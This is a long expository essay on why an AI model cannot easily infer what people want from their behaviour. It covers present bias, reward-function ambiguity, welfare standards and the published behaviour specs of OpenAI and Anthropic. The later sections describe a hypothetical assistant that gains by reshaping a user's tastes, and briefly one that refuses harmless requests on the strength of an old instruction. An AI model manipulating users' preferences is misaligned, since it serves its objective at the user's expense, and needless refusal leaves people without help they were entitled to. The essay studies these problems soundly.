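The sign at the fork helps only because the assistant starts with a short list of the kinds of agent it might face. The assistant can't replace that list by watching for longer. Three results explain why, and they are easy to confuse because each concerns behaviour that fits more than one explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume nothing about how a person plans, whereas Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows exactly how the person plans and discounts. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, ask the narrower question of whether somebody who changes their plan must be time-inconsistent.

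### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases. Together they give the policy p(R), which is what the person would do in every situation. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person would teach it nothing more. It still has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy.

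Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs the policy the person follows. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct some less obvious pairs of planner and reward function. The table applies them to Peysakhovich's dieter with ψ = 3, who chooses a donut for today and kale for tomorrow.

| Planner | What the person wants | Snacks an assistant would bring |
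|---|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation at close range | kale on both days | kale today, kale tomorrow |
| Fully rational | a donut today and kale tomorrow | donut today, kale tomorrow |
| Always picks the worst option | kale today and a donut tomorrow | kale today, donut tomorrow |
| The first planner, with the reward's sign reversed | donuts on both days | donut today, donut tomorrow |
| Follows fixed habits, whatever the reward | nothing | no reason to bring either |

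All five rows predict the dieter's choices perfectly, yet the first four between them recommend every possible combination of snacks. The fourth row uses a method that works for anyone. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. The two reversals cancel out, so −p with the reward −R behaves exactly like p with the reward R. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Everitt and colleagues about acting without knowing the reward function. Whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

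Reversing both the planner and the reward produces the same behaviour as the original pair in every environment, so we can't distinguish the two pairs by watching the person in more environments. More environments can resolve other ambiguities, as when two reward functions lead a rational agent to the same choice in one environment but different choices in another.

Their poker example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Alice has a full house that only one hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that hand. She calls. If she wants the money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she has judged from his behaviour that he will probably win. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. An observer could tell which goal she has from her reasoning, if they could read it and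 knew what each part of it stood for. Watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would also settle the matter, but only for an observer who assumes that people who know the facts act to get what they want.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data equally well, and they tend to prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether it would help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that could write them both down, and argue as follows:

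1. Take the shortest program that produces any planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour.
2. Add a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. The program now produces the policy.
3. Add another that turns the policy into one of the odd pairs, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and pairing this with a rational planner.

The odd pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. A believable account of a person, they argue, would be much longer, because it has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, people had been thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference.

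This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If those biases made somebody's behaviour complicated, a believable account can be long and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. Simplicity might then favour the believable account over one that lists the person's habits. It still wouldn't settle whether the dieter wants kale or donuts, since reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Penalising the extra minus signs doesn't help either, because a planner that picks the lowest number is as short as one that picks the highest.

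### Assumptions that people already share

People judge what others want every day, and their judgements often agree. Since the argument applies to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. Examples are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour.

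An assistant could use the same assumptions, and even quite weak ones rule out most of the entries in the table. If people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can rule out the planners that work against their own rewards. If people want things like food and health, rather than whatever they happen to be doing, the rational planner whose reward is chosen to fit its behaviour becomes much less likely. Shah and colleagues' attempt to learn people's biases without knowing any of their rewards worked only because it assumed that people are nearly rational.

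More specific assumptions are harder to agree on. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study by Slovic and Tversky, whose participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Almost everybody would agree that the dieter isn't trying to eat the worst snack available, but reasonable people differ on whether today's donut is a lapse or a treat, and the assistant needs to answer that question.

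### When the observer knows the bias exactly

Suppose the assistant knows the person's discount function, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how noisy their choices are, and can watch them forever. Skalse and Abate prove that several reward functions will still fit the person's behaviour, and that the differences between these functions matter more for people with present bias than for exponential discounters.

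The ambiguity comes from the softmax rule, under which choices depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions. If every action in some state became worth 3 more, the person would behave as before. Two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour whenever

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is an amount that may differ between states but not between actions in the same state. Researchers call this change *potential shaping*. Skalse and Abate generalise it to naive and sophisticated agents with any discount function, by computing Q in the way that the agent itself values its actions. They prove that the agent's behaviour fixes the reward function up to this kind of change and no further. They also show that every choice of Φ corresponds to some reward function, which one can build by working backwards from the final step.

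*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the same ambiguity remains for exponential discounters, however much data the observer has. It does little harm as long as the environment stays the same, because an assistant that judges plans with the person's own discount function will find the same plan best whichever reward function it has picked. To help a present-biased person keep to a plan, however, the assistant has to use a different discount function from the one that produced the behaviour. The shifts between the possible reward functions then no longer cancel, so the plan it finds best can depend on which one it picked.

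For example, two people each choose between watching television now and going for a run whose benefits arrive three steps later. Both discount hyperbolically with k = 1, so they give the run's benefits a quarter of their full weight.

| | Reward for television | Reward for the run | Values when choosing | Better without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 8 | television 4, run 2 | the run |
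| Ben | 2.5 | 2 | television 2.5, run 0.5 | television |

Ann and Ben both value television 2 more than the run when they choose, so at a choice precision of α = 1 each watches television 88% of the time. We could not tell them apart even after observing a thousand evenings. Yet Ann would be better off running and Ben would not. This also holds if we judge by exponential discounting at γ = 0.9. I made up Ann's numbers and derived Ben's using the construction in Skalse and Abate's proof, which adds some amount x to the immediate reward and x/d(t) to the reward t steps later. Here x is −1.5, and x/d(3) is −6.

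Skalse and Abate prove that for any discount function that isn't exponential, there is some environment in which every reward function has a twin that predicts the same behaviour but makes a different plan best for a time-consistent judge. Their second result covers nearly all environments, requiring only that the person's actions affect the chance of reaching some state and that the person and the judge put different weights on a reward one step away. The twin adds a bonus for entering that state and subtracts a larger amount for whatever the person does next. In the gym example, a bonus of 20 for buying a membership and a penalty of 40 for any action inside would leave the behaviour of all three agents unchanged, but would reduce the undiscounted total for joining and exercising from 13 to −7.

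Common sense rules out some of these twins, since nobody would believe that a person loves buying memberships and hates being inside gyms by exactly those amounts. It doesn't rule out all of them, because Ann's and Ben's tastes are both ordinary.

The results apply to episodic environments, which always end within a fixed number of steps. If an environment never ends, hyperbolic weights can add up to infinity. The results also cover only what an observer can learn from one environment, not from comparing several. For resolute agents, Skalse and Abate prove that twins exist but do not establish exactly which reward functions are consistent with the behaviour.

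### Changing a plan without being inconsistent

An observer might hope to identify present-biased people by their changed plans. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose between healthy and unhealthy snacks that they would receive a week later, then unexpectedly let them change their choice when the week was up. Strack and Taubinsky report that 49% chose a healthy snack in advance, but only 17% did so on the day. Economists often cite the experiment as an example of a preference reversal.

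Strack and Taubinsky show that a time-consistent person could produce the same pattern. Suppose that on 80% of days someone prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility. On the other 20% they feel overfull and prefer the healthy snack by 5. They don't know a week ahead which kind of day it will be, so the expected advantage of the healthy snack is

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

A person may order a healthy snack in advance and then switch to an unhealthy one four times out of five when the day comes, even though their tastes haven't changed and they haven't misjudged anything. The advance choice reflects how strongly they feel on each kind of day, while a count of the switches does not.

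To match the experiment, Strack and Taubinsky suppose that 35% of the participants are like this. The other 65% have the same tastes but already know what kind of day it will be, so a fifth of them, or 13% of all participants, choose the healthy snack in advance and keep it. In total, 48% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% choose it on the day. Nobody switches from the unhealthy snack to the healthy one, which fits Read and van Leeuwen's finding that such switches were much rarer than the reverse.

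Strack and Taubinsky prove a general result for cases in which the options lie along a line and a person likes them less the further they are from a favourite. This includes any choice between two snacks. An observer who knows the person's full advance ranking can rule out time consistency only if the person prefers one option in advance and then prefers another to it every time. A participant who picks the healthy snack in advance could therefore be time consistent even if they would want it on only a few days when the time came.

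This result shows that a time-consistent explanation is possible, but not that it is likely. If somebody picks the healthy snack on 17% of days, that explanation requires their preference for it on those days to be, on average, at least 4.9 times as strong as their preference for the unhealthy snack on the other days. At 1% of days, it would have to be at least 99 times as strong. An assistant with sensible beliefs about appetite could accept that explanation in the first case and reject it in the second. Equally, anyone whose choice on the day ever differs from their plan might be time-inconsistent.

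Observing choices in more detail doesn't remove the problem. Suppose someone plans to divide a sum equally between two days, but on the first day takes either five sevenths or one third of it, with equal probability. Assuming a standard form of utility, Strack and Taubinsky find that the inferred present bias depends on what the person learned between the two decisions.

| What the person learns on the first day | Inferred β |
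|---|---|
| how much they need that day | 0.67 (present bias) |
| how much they will need the next day | 1.2 (extra weight on the future) |
| a bit of both, such as which day a costly errand falls on | 1 (time-consistent) |

Tastes seem to vary a lot from day to day. When Sadoff and colleagues measured people's tendency to switch towards unhealthier food on two occasions, the correlation between the two measurements was between 0.2 and 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that stable differences between people could therefore explain only 4% to 11% of the variation in switching. This is good evidence against treating one switch as a fact about somebody's character, but weaker evidence against present bias itself, because a bias that everybody shared equally would not show up as a difference between people.

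### Changing the delay

An observer who can change the delays could tell Ann and Ben apart. If the benefits of the run arrived after one step instead of three, Ann would value both options at 4 and choose the run half the time. Ben would value television at 2.5 and the run at 1, and choose the run 18% of the time.

Asking Ann and Ben in advance also distinguishes them. Ten steps before the evening, Ann values the run at 0.57 and television at 0.36, so she would rather commit herself to the run. Ben values them at 0.14 and 0.23, so he would still choose television. Pairing an advance choice with a later one gives an assistant much more evidence than either choice alone.

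But these comparisons assume that television is worth the same to Ann however and whenever she chooses it. Without this assumption, one can treat the advance choice and the evening as a single larger environment, and Skalse and Abate's result for nearly all environments applies again. The extra data helps because the assumption restricts the rewards. Restricting rewards can also help with rational agents. If rewards depend only on a person's state, and not on their action, then behaviour can determine the rewards up to a constant, although *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that this depends on how actions lead from one state to another.

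Advance choices are also biased. Read and van Leeuwen found that people's current appetite significantly affected what they chose for the following week. A shopping list written when hungry partly reflects that hunger, and an assistant that treated the list as the person's considered preference would mistake the effect of hunger for what the person wants. Tastes also vary from day to day, which is another reason to collect several pairs of choices from the same person rather than one.

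### A price that does not depend on mood

The snack example works because choices show which snack a person prefers but not by how much. Strack and Taubinsky suggest measuring the strength of the preference with a second good, such as a small payment to be made later. Suppose that, when choosing in advance, someone would give up $1 of this payment to get the healthy snack. On the day, they would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. On average, they would then give up 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 for the healthy snack on the day. A time-consistent person would have offered that amount in advance, so the $1 is evidence of inconsistency.

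Augenblick and Rabin used this approach with unpleasant work, and paid people later whether they decided in advance or on the day. A person with quasi-hyperbolic discounting should ask for 1/β times as much on the day as in advance, on average. With β = 0.8, somebody who would do the work for $10 when asked in advance would want an average of $12.50 on the day.

The method works only if the payment has the same value in every mood. This is plausible for small sums paid later, but much less so for large sums when people's incomes fluctuate. The second good could also be work due in a year, because people are unlikely to learn anything in a week that changes how much they will mind doing it.

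If the value of the second good shifts, the data give only a range for β. In an earlier experiment, Augenblick and colleagues asked people to divide work between two dates, both close enough for plans to change. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that any β from 0.66 to 1.12 fits the results, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates. That range includes strong present bias, no present bias, and the opposite of present bias.

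An assistant would also have to ask the same person for prices many times. Experiments that ask each participant once can estimate the average bias of a group, but an assistant has to decide what to do for one person.

### Offers to commit

As the gym contract showed, a real demand for commitment devices would rule out the consistent explanation of the snack data. But we could not tell from that demand how strong the bias is, and it could also come from a person who finds it unpleasant to resist temptation, like Gul and Pesendorfer's diner.

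Real demand for commitment is a noisy signal. Strack and Taubinsky cite work by Carrera and colleagues, which shows that it can mislead in both directions. Some people with present bias refuse a contract to keep their options open, as Strotz suggested, and some people without it sign up because they make mistakes when deciding. Suppose that one person in ten has present bias and always accepts, and that a tenth of everybody else accepts by mistake. Out of 1,000 people, 100 accept for the expected reason and 90 by mistake, so almost half of the contracts are held by people who don't need them. (The figures are invented.)

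Combining data on commitment choices with data on changed plans helps only to a limited extent. Augenblick and colleagues found that people who wanted commitment tended to have lower estimates of β, which suggests that wanting commitment is some evidence of present bias. But day-to-day tastes remain uncertain both among people who accept a contract and among those who refuse it, so neither group's β can be estimated precisely from its changed plans.

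### Interventions that separate two explanations

An assistant can also change what happens to a person and watch how they respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this works for people who misperceive results. In its setup, a person repeatedly chooses between options and learns which succeed, while an observer sees the choices but not the results.

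Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the person mistakes half of its failures for successes. To them, it seems to succeed 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the person misperceives every option in this way, their choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose options really do succeed as often as they seem to the first person. An observer therefore cannot tell which of the two it is watching, however many choices it sees.

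Suppose an observer can make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person would lose faith in it, but a person with confirmation bias, who explains away the failures of things they trust, would keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer can tell the two apart with arbitrarily little error by forcing enough failures, provided the person starts out confident enough in the option. They leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

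The same test can fail when the distortion doesn't depend on what the person believes. Someone who overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure will respond to forced failures exactly as an unbiased person would. An intervention is useful only if the rival explanations predict different responses to it, so the observer has to know those explanations before choosing a test. Another drawback is that an assistant using this test has to make things go wrong for the person it is supposed to help.

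Interventions can create the behaviour they were meant to measure. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like the products. The purchases could mean that the buyers are rational and now want the products, or that they want what they always wanted and the adverts have overridden their planning. The second explanation is less plausible when the intervention is a sign that only states a fact.

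### Asking the person

Often the easiest way to get more evidence is to ask. An assistant could ask Ann and Ben the next morning whether they wish they had gone for a run, and would probably learn more from their answers than from seeing them watch television on a thousand evenings.

What people say they want is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's construction applies to it too. Under a reversed planner, someone who says "I want to eat less sugar" wants to eat more. Further questions cannot rule this out, because the reversed planner would reverse those answers as well. The assumption that people usually mean what they say does rule it out, and it is about as safe as a normative assumption can be.

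The assumption is less safe when the question is subtle. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. When people are asked probably matters too. Ann may well give a different answer on the sofa than she would the next morning, and the difference could come from present bias or from having learned overnight how tired she was.

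## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should count

Ann watches television tonight and tomorrow wishes she had gone for a run. An assistant that asked her what she wanted both times would get two sincere but conflicting answers, and would still have to decide which to act on. People who design inference methods make that choice before they see any data. Evans and colleagues treat the rewards of the café and the donut as what Alice wants, and her hyperbolic discounting as a defect in how she pursues it. Peysakhovich takes system 2's reward as the person's goal. An assistant built on a different assumption would offer different help in response to the same behaviour.

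### Several standards and one donut

Economists have several ways to judge whether an intervention leaves a conflicted person better off. O'Donoghue and Rabin take a long-run view, scoring each choice as it looks from an imagined earlier date when the person has nothing to decide and gives every later period equal weight. Because that date is hypothetical, an assistant would have to approximate this view with choices that people make in advance. Gul and Pesendorfer use the person's ranking of menus before eating, which reflects both the food and the effort of resisting temptation.

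In their 2009 article *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel avoid deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences should count. They compare choices between the same options under different *frames*. A frame is a circumstance, such as timing or the order of display, that affects how people choose without changing what they get. They count one option as better than a second only if the person never picks the second when both are available, whatever the frame.

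The dieter with ψ = 3, who eats a donut today but orders kale for tomorrow, shows how far these standards diverge. Suppose both snacks are on the table. An assistant could keep reminding the dieter about the diet until they take the kale, though the donut would still be in view and no easier to resist. Or it could remove the donut before the dieter sees it.

| Standard | Reminder, with the donut in view | Donut removed |
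|---|---|---|
| Choice on the day, as in rational-actor inference | worse | worse |
| Long-run view | better | better |
| System 2's reward, ignoring control cost | better | better |
| Ranking of menus | worse | better |
| Choices that agree across frames | no answer | no answer |

The reminder fails under the ranking of menus because, as with ψ = 5, resisting the donut hurts this person more than the kale helps them. The last row has no answers because the person picks kale in advance and the donut on the day.

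The long-run view and system 2's reward agree here because a long enough delay removes nearly all of system 1's influence. They can differ when an assistant has to use real advance choices. A person with ψ = 4 orders a donut for tomorrow and kale for the day after, so someone has to decide how far in advance a choice must be made to count.

Bernheim and Rangel's standard gives answers where the frames agree. Suppose the dieter ranks kale above an apple and an apple above a donut in advance, but on the day ranks the donut first, then kale, then the apple. Kale ranks above the apple both times, so an assistant could safely replace the apple with kale. It still couldn't decide about the donut, the only thing the dieter needs help with, because the donut's rank against the other two changes. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard a choice when separate evidence shows that the person misunderstood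 the options, as when someone eats a donut believing it is sugar-free. That exception doesn't apply to the dieter, who knows what a donut is.

### What the dual-system standard takes for granted

Peysakhovich's claim that dual-system models give a clear welfare standard depends entirely on his condition that system 2's reward is the person's true utility. An analyst using a hyperbolic model has to choose between a person's selves at different times, and one using a dual-system model still has to choose between two systems that are present together. The person's behaviour gives no reason to choose system 2, because the model would predict every snack choice equally well if the person's real interests lay with system 1 or with some combination of the two.

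Eating a donut is pleasant, so one might reasonably add that pleasure to system 2's reward. With the original numbers, the donut is then worth 1 − 1 = 0 and the kale 0 + 1 = 1, so kale is still better. Suppose instead that system 1's reward for the donut is 3 and ψ falls from 3 to 1. Control cost depends only on the product of the two, so the person behaves exactly as before, today and at every delay. But the donut is now worth 3 − 1 = 2, more than the kale's 1. Behaviour shows how strongly the donut tempts the person, but not how much of that temptation is enjoyment. Somebody who craves cigarettes but barely enjoys them could act just like somebody who loves smoking.

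People wouldn't always side with their own system 2, either. Peysakhovich notes evidence that the two systems also differ over risk, altruism and moral decisions. For example, someone's first impulse might be to lend money to a friend in trouble, before they talk themselves out of it. An assistant that served system 2 would treat the generous impulse as a temptation and help the person resist it, which would appall some people even if others were grateful.

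System 2's reward can still be a good standard for a person who has adopted it. A dieter who tells the assistant to hold them to the diet has decided which of their preferences should count when they choose what to eat, so the assistant can give the same answer on Monday as on Friday.

### The rational agent who may not be there

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that people have the underlying preferences these standards are meant to identify. Their 2016 article *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* criticises an approach they see across behavioural economics. The economist assumes that each person has coherent preferences that stay the same across contexts, attributes any choice that varies with context to error, and tries to work out what the person would have chosen without the error. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, and it treats a human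 being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell that distorts how the agent's wishes are expressed.

If people have coherent inner preferences, some mental process must produce them, and it must still work without ignorance, inattention and bad reasoning. Psychologists' accounts of choice contain no such process. They explain why somebody takes the cake at the front of a counter by what catches the eye and what the person then feels like eating, and they explain the choices that economists count as correct in the same way. An economist who calls one kind of choice an error is adding a requirement of consistency that isn't part of the psychology.

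Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that a person's preferences can be inconsistent even when their reasoning is free of error. They imagine a person called SuperReasoner, who has ordinary human feelings but perfect information, attention and powers of reasoning. SuperReasoner feels like cake in a cafeteria that displays the cake first, and like fruit in one that displays the fruit first. SuperReasoner knows all about the effect of the display and has made no mistake of fact or logic, because facts and logic don't determine whether to want cake. Giving SuperReasoner perfect self-control would help only if we already knew which of the two desires needed controlling.

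Inverse reinforcement learning with a bias term also treats a person as a rational inner agent, represented by the reward function, inside a psychological shell, represented by the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't tell from behaviour which pair of reward and planner (the process that turns a reward into choices) is right. If Infante and colleagues are right, there may be no right pair, in which case even a normative assumption that everybody accepted would make observers agree on an answer without making it correct.

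Bernheim replied to this kind of criticism in 2016, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, by narrowing what counts as a mistake. An analyst can say that someone chose badly because they misunderstood their options without assuming an inner agent. If Beth walks to a noodle shop that has closed, her goal isn't in dispute, and telling her that it has closed is enough. Much of the help people want from an assistant is of this kind. But the reply doesn't apply to the dieter, who understands the options.

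A better reply for the dieter's case is that people themselves complain about their behaviour, as when a smoker wishes to quit. Such a person has taken a side in their own conflict, and an assistant can support that side without assuming that it is the real person and the other side is a malfunction. Sugden's *The Community of Advantage* (2018) describes people who instead treat each of their changing desires as their own and see no fault in the changes. He would judge an arrangement by how much opportunity it gives people to get what they want at the time. Both kinds of people probably exist, since only some of Toussaert's subjects wanted the tempting story made unavailable.

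The objection is therefore much stronger against an assistant that watches the dieter and tells them what they really want than against one that does what the dieter asked.

### Regret over too much self-control

Kivetz and Keinan found that the reflective view often favours indulgence over virtue. In their 2006 article *Repenting Hyperopia* (hyperopia is long-sightedness), they studied how people feel about past choices between the two, such as between work and pleasure. Soon after the event, people tended to regret the indulgence, but as more time passed, they increasingly regretted having chosen work. They attribute this to guilt about indulgence fading while the sense of having missed out on life's pleasures grows.

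If an assistant asks Ann whether she wishes she had gone for a run, her answer could therefore depend on whether it asks the next morning or five years later. Someone who declined every slice of birthday cake for a decade may come to think the diet was a mistake.

Regret late in life is distorted too. A holiday leaves vivid memories, while the benefits of overtime, such as savings or a better job, are spread over later years, and few people connect them to a particular evening's work. Someone looking back also no longer faces the consequences the younger person was trying to avoid. So although the finding is good evidence that people don't always favor restraint on reflection, it gives little reason to treat a person's oldest self as the best judge.

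Present-bias models can miss excessive self-control if the designer allows only values of β below 1. A person with β = 1.5 and δ = 1 would choose overtime worth 3 later over an evening off worth 4 now, because the overtime counts as 4.5. The evening off was better from O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run view, so a helpful assistant would tell this person to go home. An assistant that can't represent a β above 1 would interpret the choice as discipline and schedule more overtime.

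### Whether giving in is irrational

Philosophers disagree about whether yielding to temptation is irrational. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, discusses someone who streams a TV show during a coffee break and whose preferences change and then change back.

| When | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | one episode | none | two |
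| After the first episode | two | one episode | none |
| After the second episode | one episode | none | two |

A sophisticated viewer foresees that watching one episode will lead to watching two. Before the break, the viewer considers two the worst outcome and so watches none, despite always preferring one episode to none. The viewer would do better by watching one and resisting the second, but resisting means acting against the preferences they have after the first episode. According to Thoma, rational choice theorists usually assume, without argument, that a rational act serves the agent's current preferences over outcomes. On that assumption, resisting the second episode is irrational.

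David Gauthier tried to avoid this conclusion by assessing ways of deliberating instead of single acts. In his example, two farmers could each gain from the other's help with the harvest. Farmer A's field ripens first. Once B has helped, A would rather not return the favour. B foresees this, so both harvest alone. A would do better if he were someone who kept an assurance whenever keeping it left him better off than if he had never given it. The same rule applies to the coffee break, when a viewer has resolved to stop after one episode. The viewer compares stopping with what would have happened without the resolution, which is no television at all. Even while tempted to keep watching, the viewer prefers one episode to none, and so stops.

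Thoma objects that the viewer's preferences change, unlike the farmers'. After the first episode, the way of deliberating that best satisfies the viewer's current preferences leads to a second episode. Gauthier's rule is best only according to the earlier preferences, so defending it requires a reason to use those. Thoma also rejects the idea that resisting is a fair bargain between the person's successive selves.

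One could instead say that the person has a deeper standard that their preferences temporarily misrepresent. If that standard shifts too, the problem returns. If it is stable, resisting temptation is rational simply because it serves that standard, and Gauthier's rule adds almost nothing. Thoma thinks a stable standard makes the best sense of temptation, but Infante and colleagues attack this view because it requires something fixed underneath the preferences people act on. A designer who calls the second episode a mistake has to take a position in this dispute.

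In the coffee break example, the assistant can sometimes help without taking a position on which preferences should count. It could offer, before the break, to close the app after one episode. A sophisticated viewer would otherwise watch nothing, and prefers one episode to none before, during and after the break, so all three rankings favour the lock. The viewer may complain when the app closes, but would still rather have watched one episode than none. A naive viewer would otherwise have watched two episodes, so the lock makes the evening worse by the ranking they hold when the app closes, and the assistant again has to choose between rankings. Whether a lock is contentious therefore depends partly on how much the person foresees.

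### Tastes that change because of the help

These standards are all ways of choosing among preferences that already exist. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people form many of their preferences while using the systems that try to learn them. In one example, YouTube's recommendations turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, from passing urges through practical goals and personal commitments to broad values, and cite research suggesting that each layer changes over time.

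Asking people what they want influences their answers. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the probabilities are identical. An assistant that asks "Do you want to keep to your diet?" may well get a different answer from one that asks "Do you fancy a treat?", and neither answer simply reflects a preference the person already had.

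*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change, including through the assistant's actions. An invented example shows the problem. A listener gets a reward of 4 a week from pop and 1 from opera. After ten weeks of hearing only opera, the same listener would get 8 from opera and 3 from pop.

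The assistant should play pop according to the listener's current tastes but opera according to their later ones. If it maximises enjoyment as the listener feels it at the time, it does better by changing the listener's tastes, because enjoyment of 8 a week soon makes up for ten poor weeks of opera. The calculation would be the same for ten weeks of slot-machine videos. An assistant that stuck to the original tastes would avoid that danger, but it would never introduce anybody to opera, and it would keep playing pop to a listener who had outgrown it.

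Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI assistant should aim for. Each one either gave the assistant a reason to influence people in ways they might not want or made it too cautious to be useful. The researchers concluded that there may be no simple solution.

Kanwal and Tran ask which kinds of influence to allow, rather than which preferences to satisfy. They want people's values to develop coherently, with good information and protection against manipulation, in ways that people endorse on reflection and that leave them better able to choose under uncertainty. These criteria distinguish some cases that adding up satisfied preferences can't. A love of opera that someone developed by reading about it and choosing to persist is more legitimate than a taste for slot machines that someone acquired from autoplay late at night.

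Endorsement on reflection is the least reliable of these tests, because a change in someone's tastes can also change how they reflect. The new fan of slot-machine videos may sincerely endorse the habit. Examining how the change came about partly avoids this problem, but it requires a record of the process and someone to judge it. Avoiding all influence is impossible. Kanwal and Tran point out that any design makes some actions easier and others harder, and that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately.

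### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Companies that build chatbots have had to choose a standard anyway, and two of them publish theirs. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

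According to the OpenAI guidance quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval will fail people in the cases they didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own and risks paternalism. OpenAI therefore asks GPT to consider how the user might respond if they had relevant information, saw consequences they have overlooked, or had a chance to think. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can suggest that they may regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made.

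The model uses the user's considered preferences to decide what to bring up, but follows the user's instruction when it acts. Infante and colleagues' objection is weak against this rule because the model never has to act on a theory of the user's inner self.

It is harder to decide which preference should count when a user has asked the model to restrain them. For example, a user might tell GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, then later ask for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, as thezvi describes it, a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same authority. GPT checks whether the user means to make an exception, and places the order if they confirm. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that GPT should not ask if the order is cupcakes for a child's class, since the user was worried about impulse purchases.

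thezvi thinks that users should be able to tie themselves to the mast more firmly than this, with an earlier instruction that at least makes an override a considerable nuisance. The models of temptation support him. A confirmation question helps somebody who has forgotten the diet, but the dieter with ψ = 3 hasn't forgotten it, and wants the cake just as much after the question as before. The question resembles a gym contract with a penalty close to zero, which the member breaks as soon as exercising becomes unpleasant. If the instruction had instead allowed GPT to order sweets only for the next day, this dieter would have chosen kale.

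OpenAI's rule also has merits. A user may have a good reason for the exception that they would rather not explain, and some people sign up for restrictions by mistake. A model that refuses a clear, harmless request because of an old message has considerable power over its user. A lock that users set themselves, with a delay they choose, would avoid most of these problems without leaving the decision to the model.

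Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to attend to people's immediate wants and deeper goals, and to give weight to their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It warns against technology that serves short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests, and says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend does them good. Under the constitution, it matters whether people who rely on Claude would endorse doing so on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills should get a different kind of help. If a person chooses something risky that mainly affects themselves, Claude may express concern but should respect the decision.

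OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents agree more than their styles suggest. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Both documents rely on the model's guess about what a person would endorse after thinking, and neither lets that guess overrule a clear choice about the person's own life. The guess has a larger role in Anthropic's document, where it affects how Claude helps as well as what it mentions. Claude's help therefore depends more on a judgment that, as Kivetz and Keinan's results suggest, can differ between next week and ten years from now.

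Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes text for documents like these. It describes the model as a thoughtful, caring adviser who doesn't make the decision and often needs to ask questions before giving advice. It acknowledges that such an adviser can become annoying or start to push an agenda. Leading models given its example questions raised fewer of the relevant considerations than its author wanted.

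Published rules also describe intended behavior, which models may not yet match. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and it is testing new ways to train its models on these values. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so a company that builds a product on GPT can set a different balance between what a user requests and the user's longer-term interest. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with its balance.

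## Recommender systems that treat time spent as a sign of value

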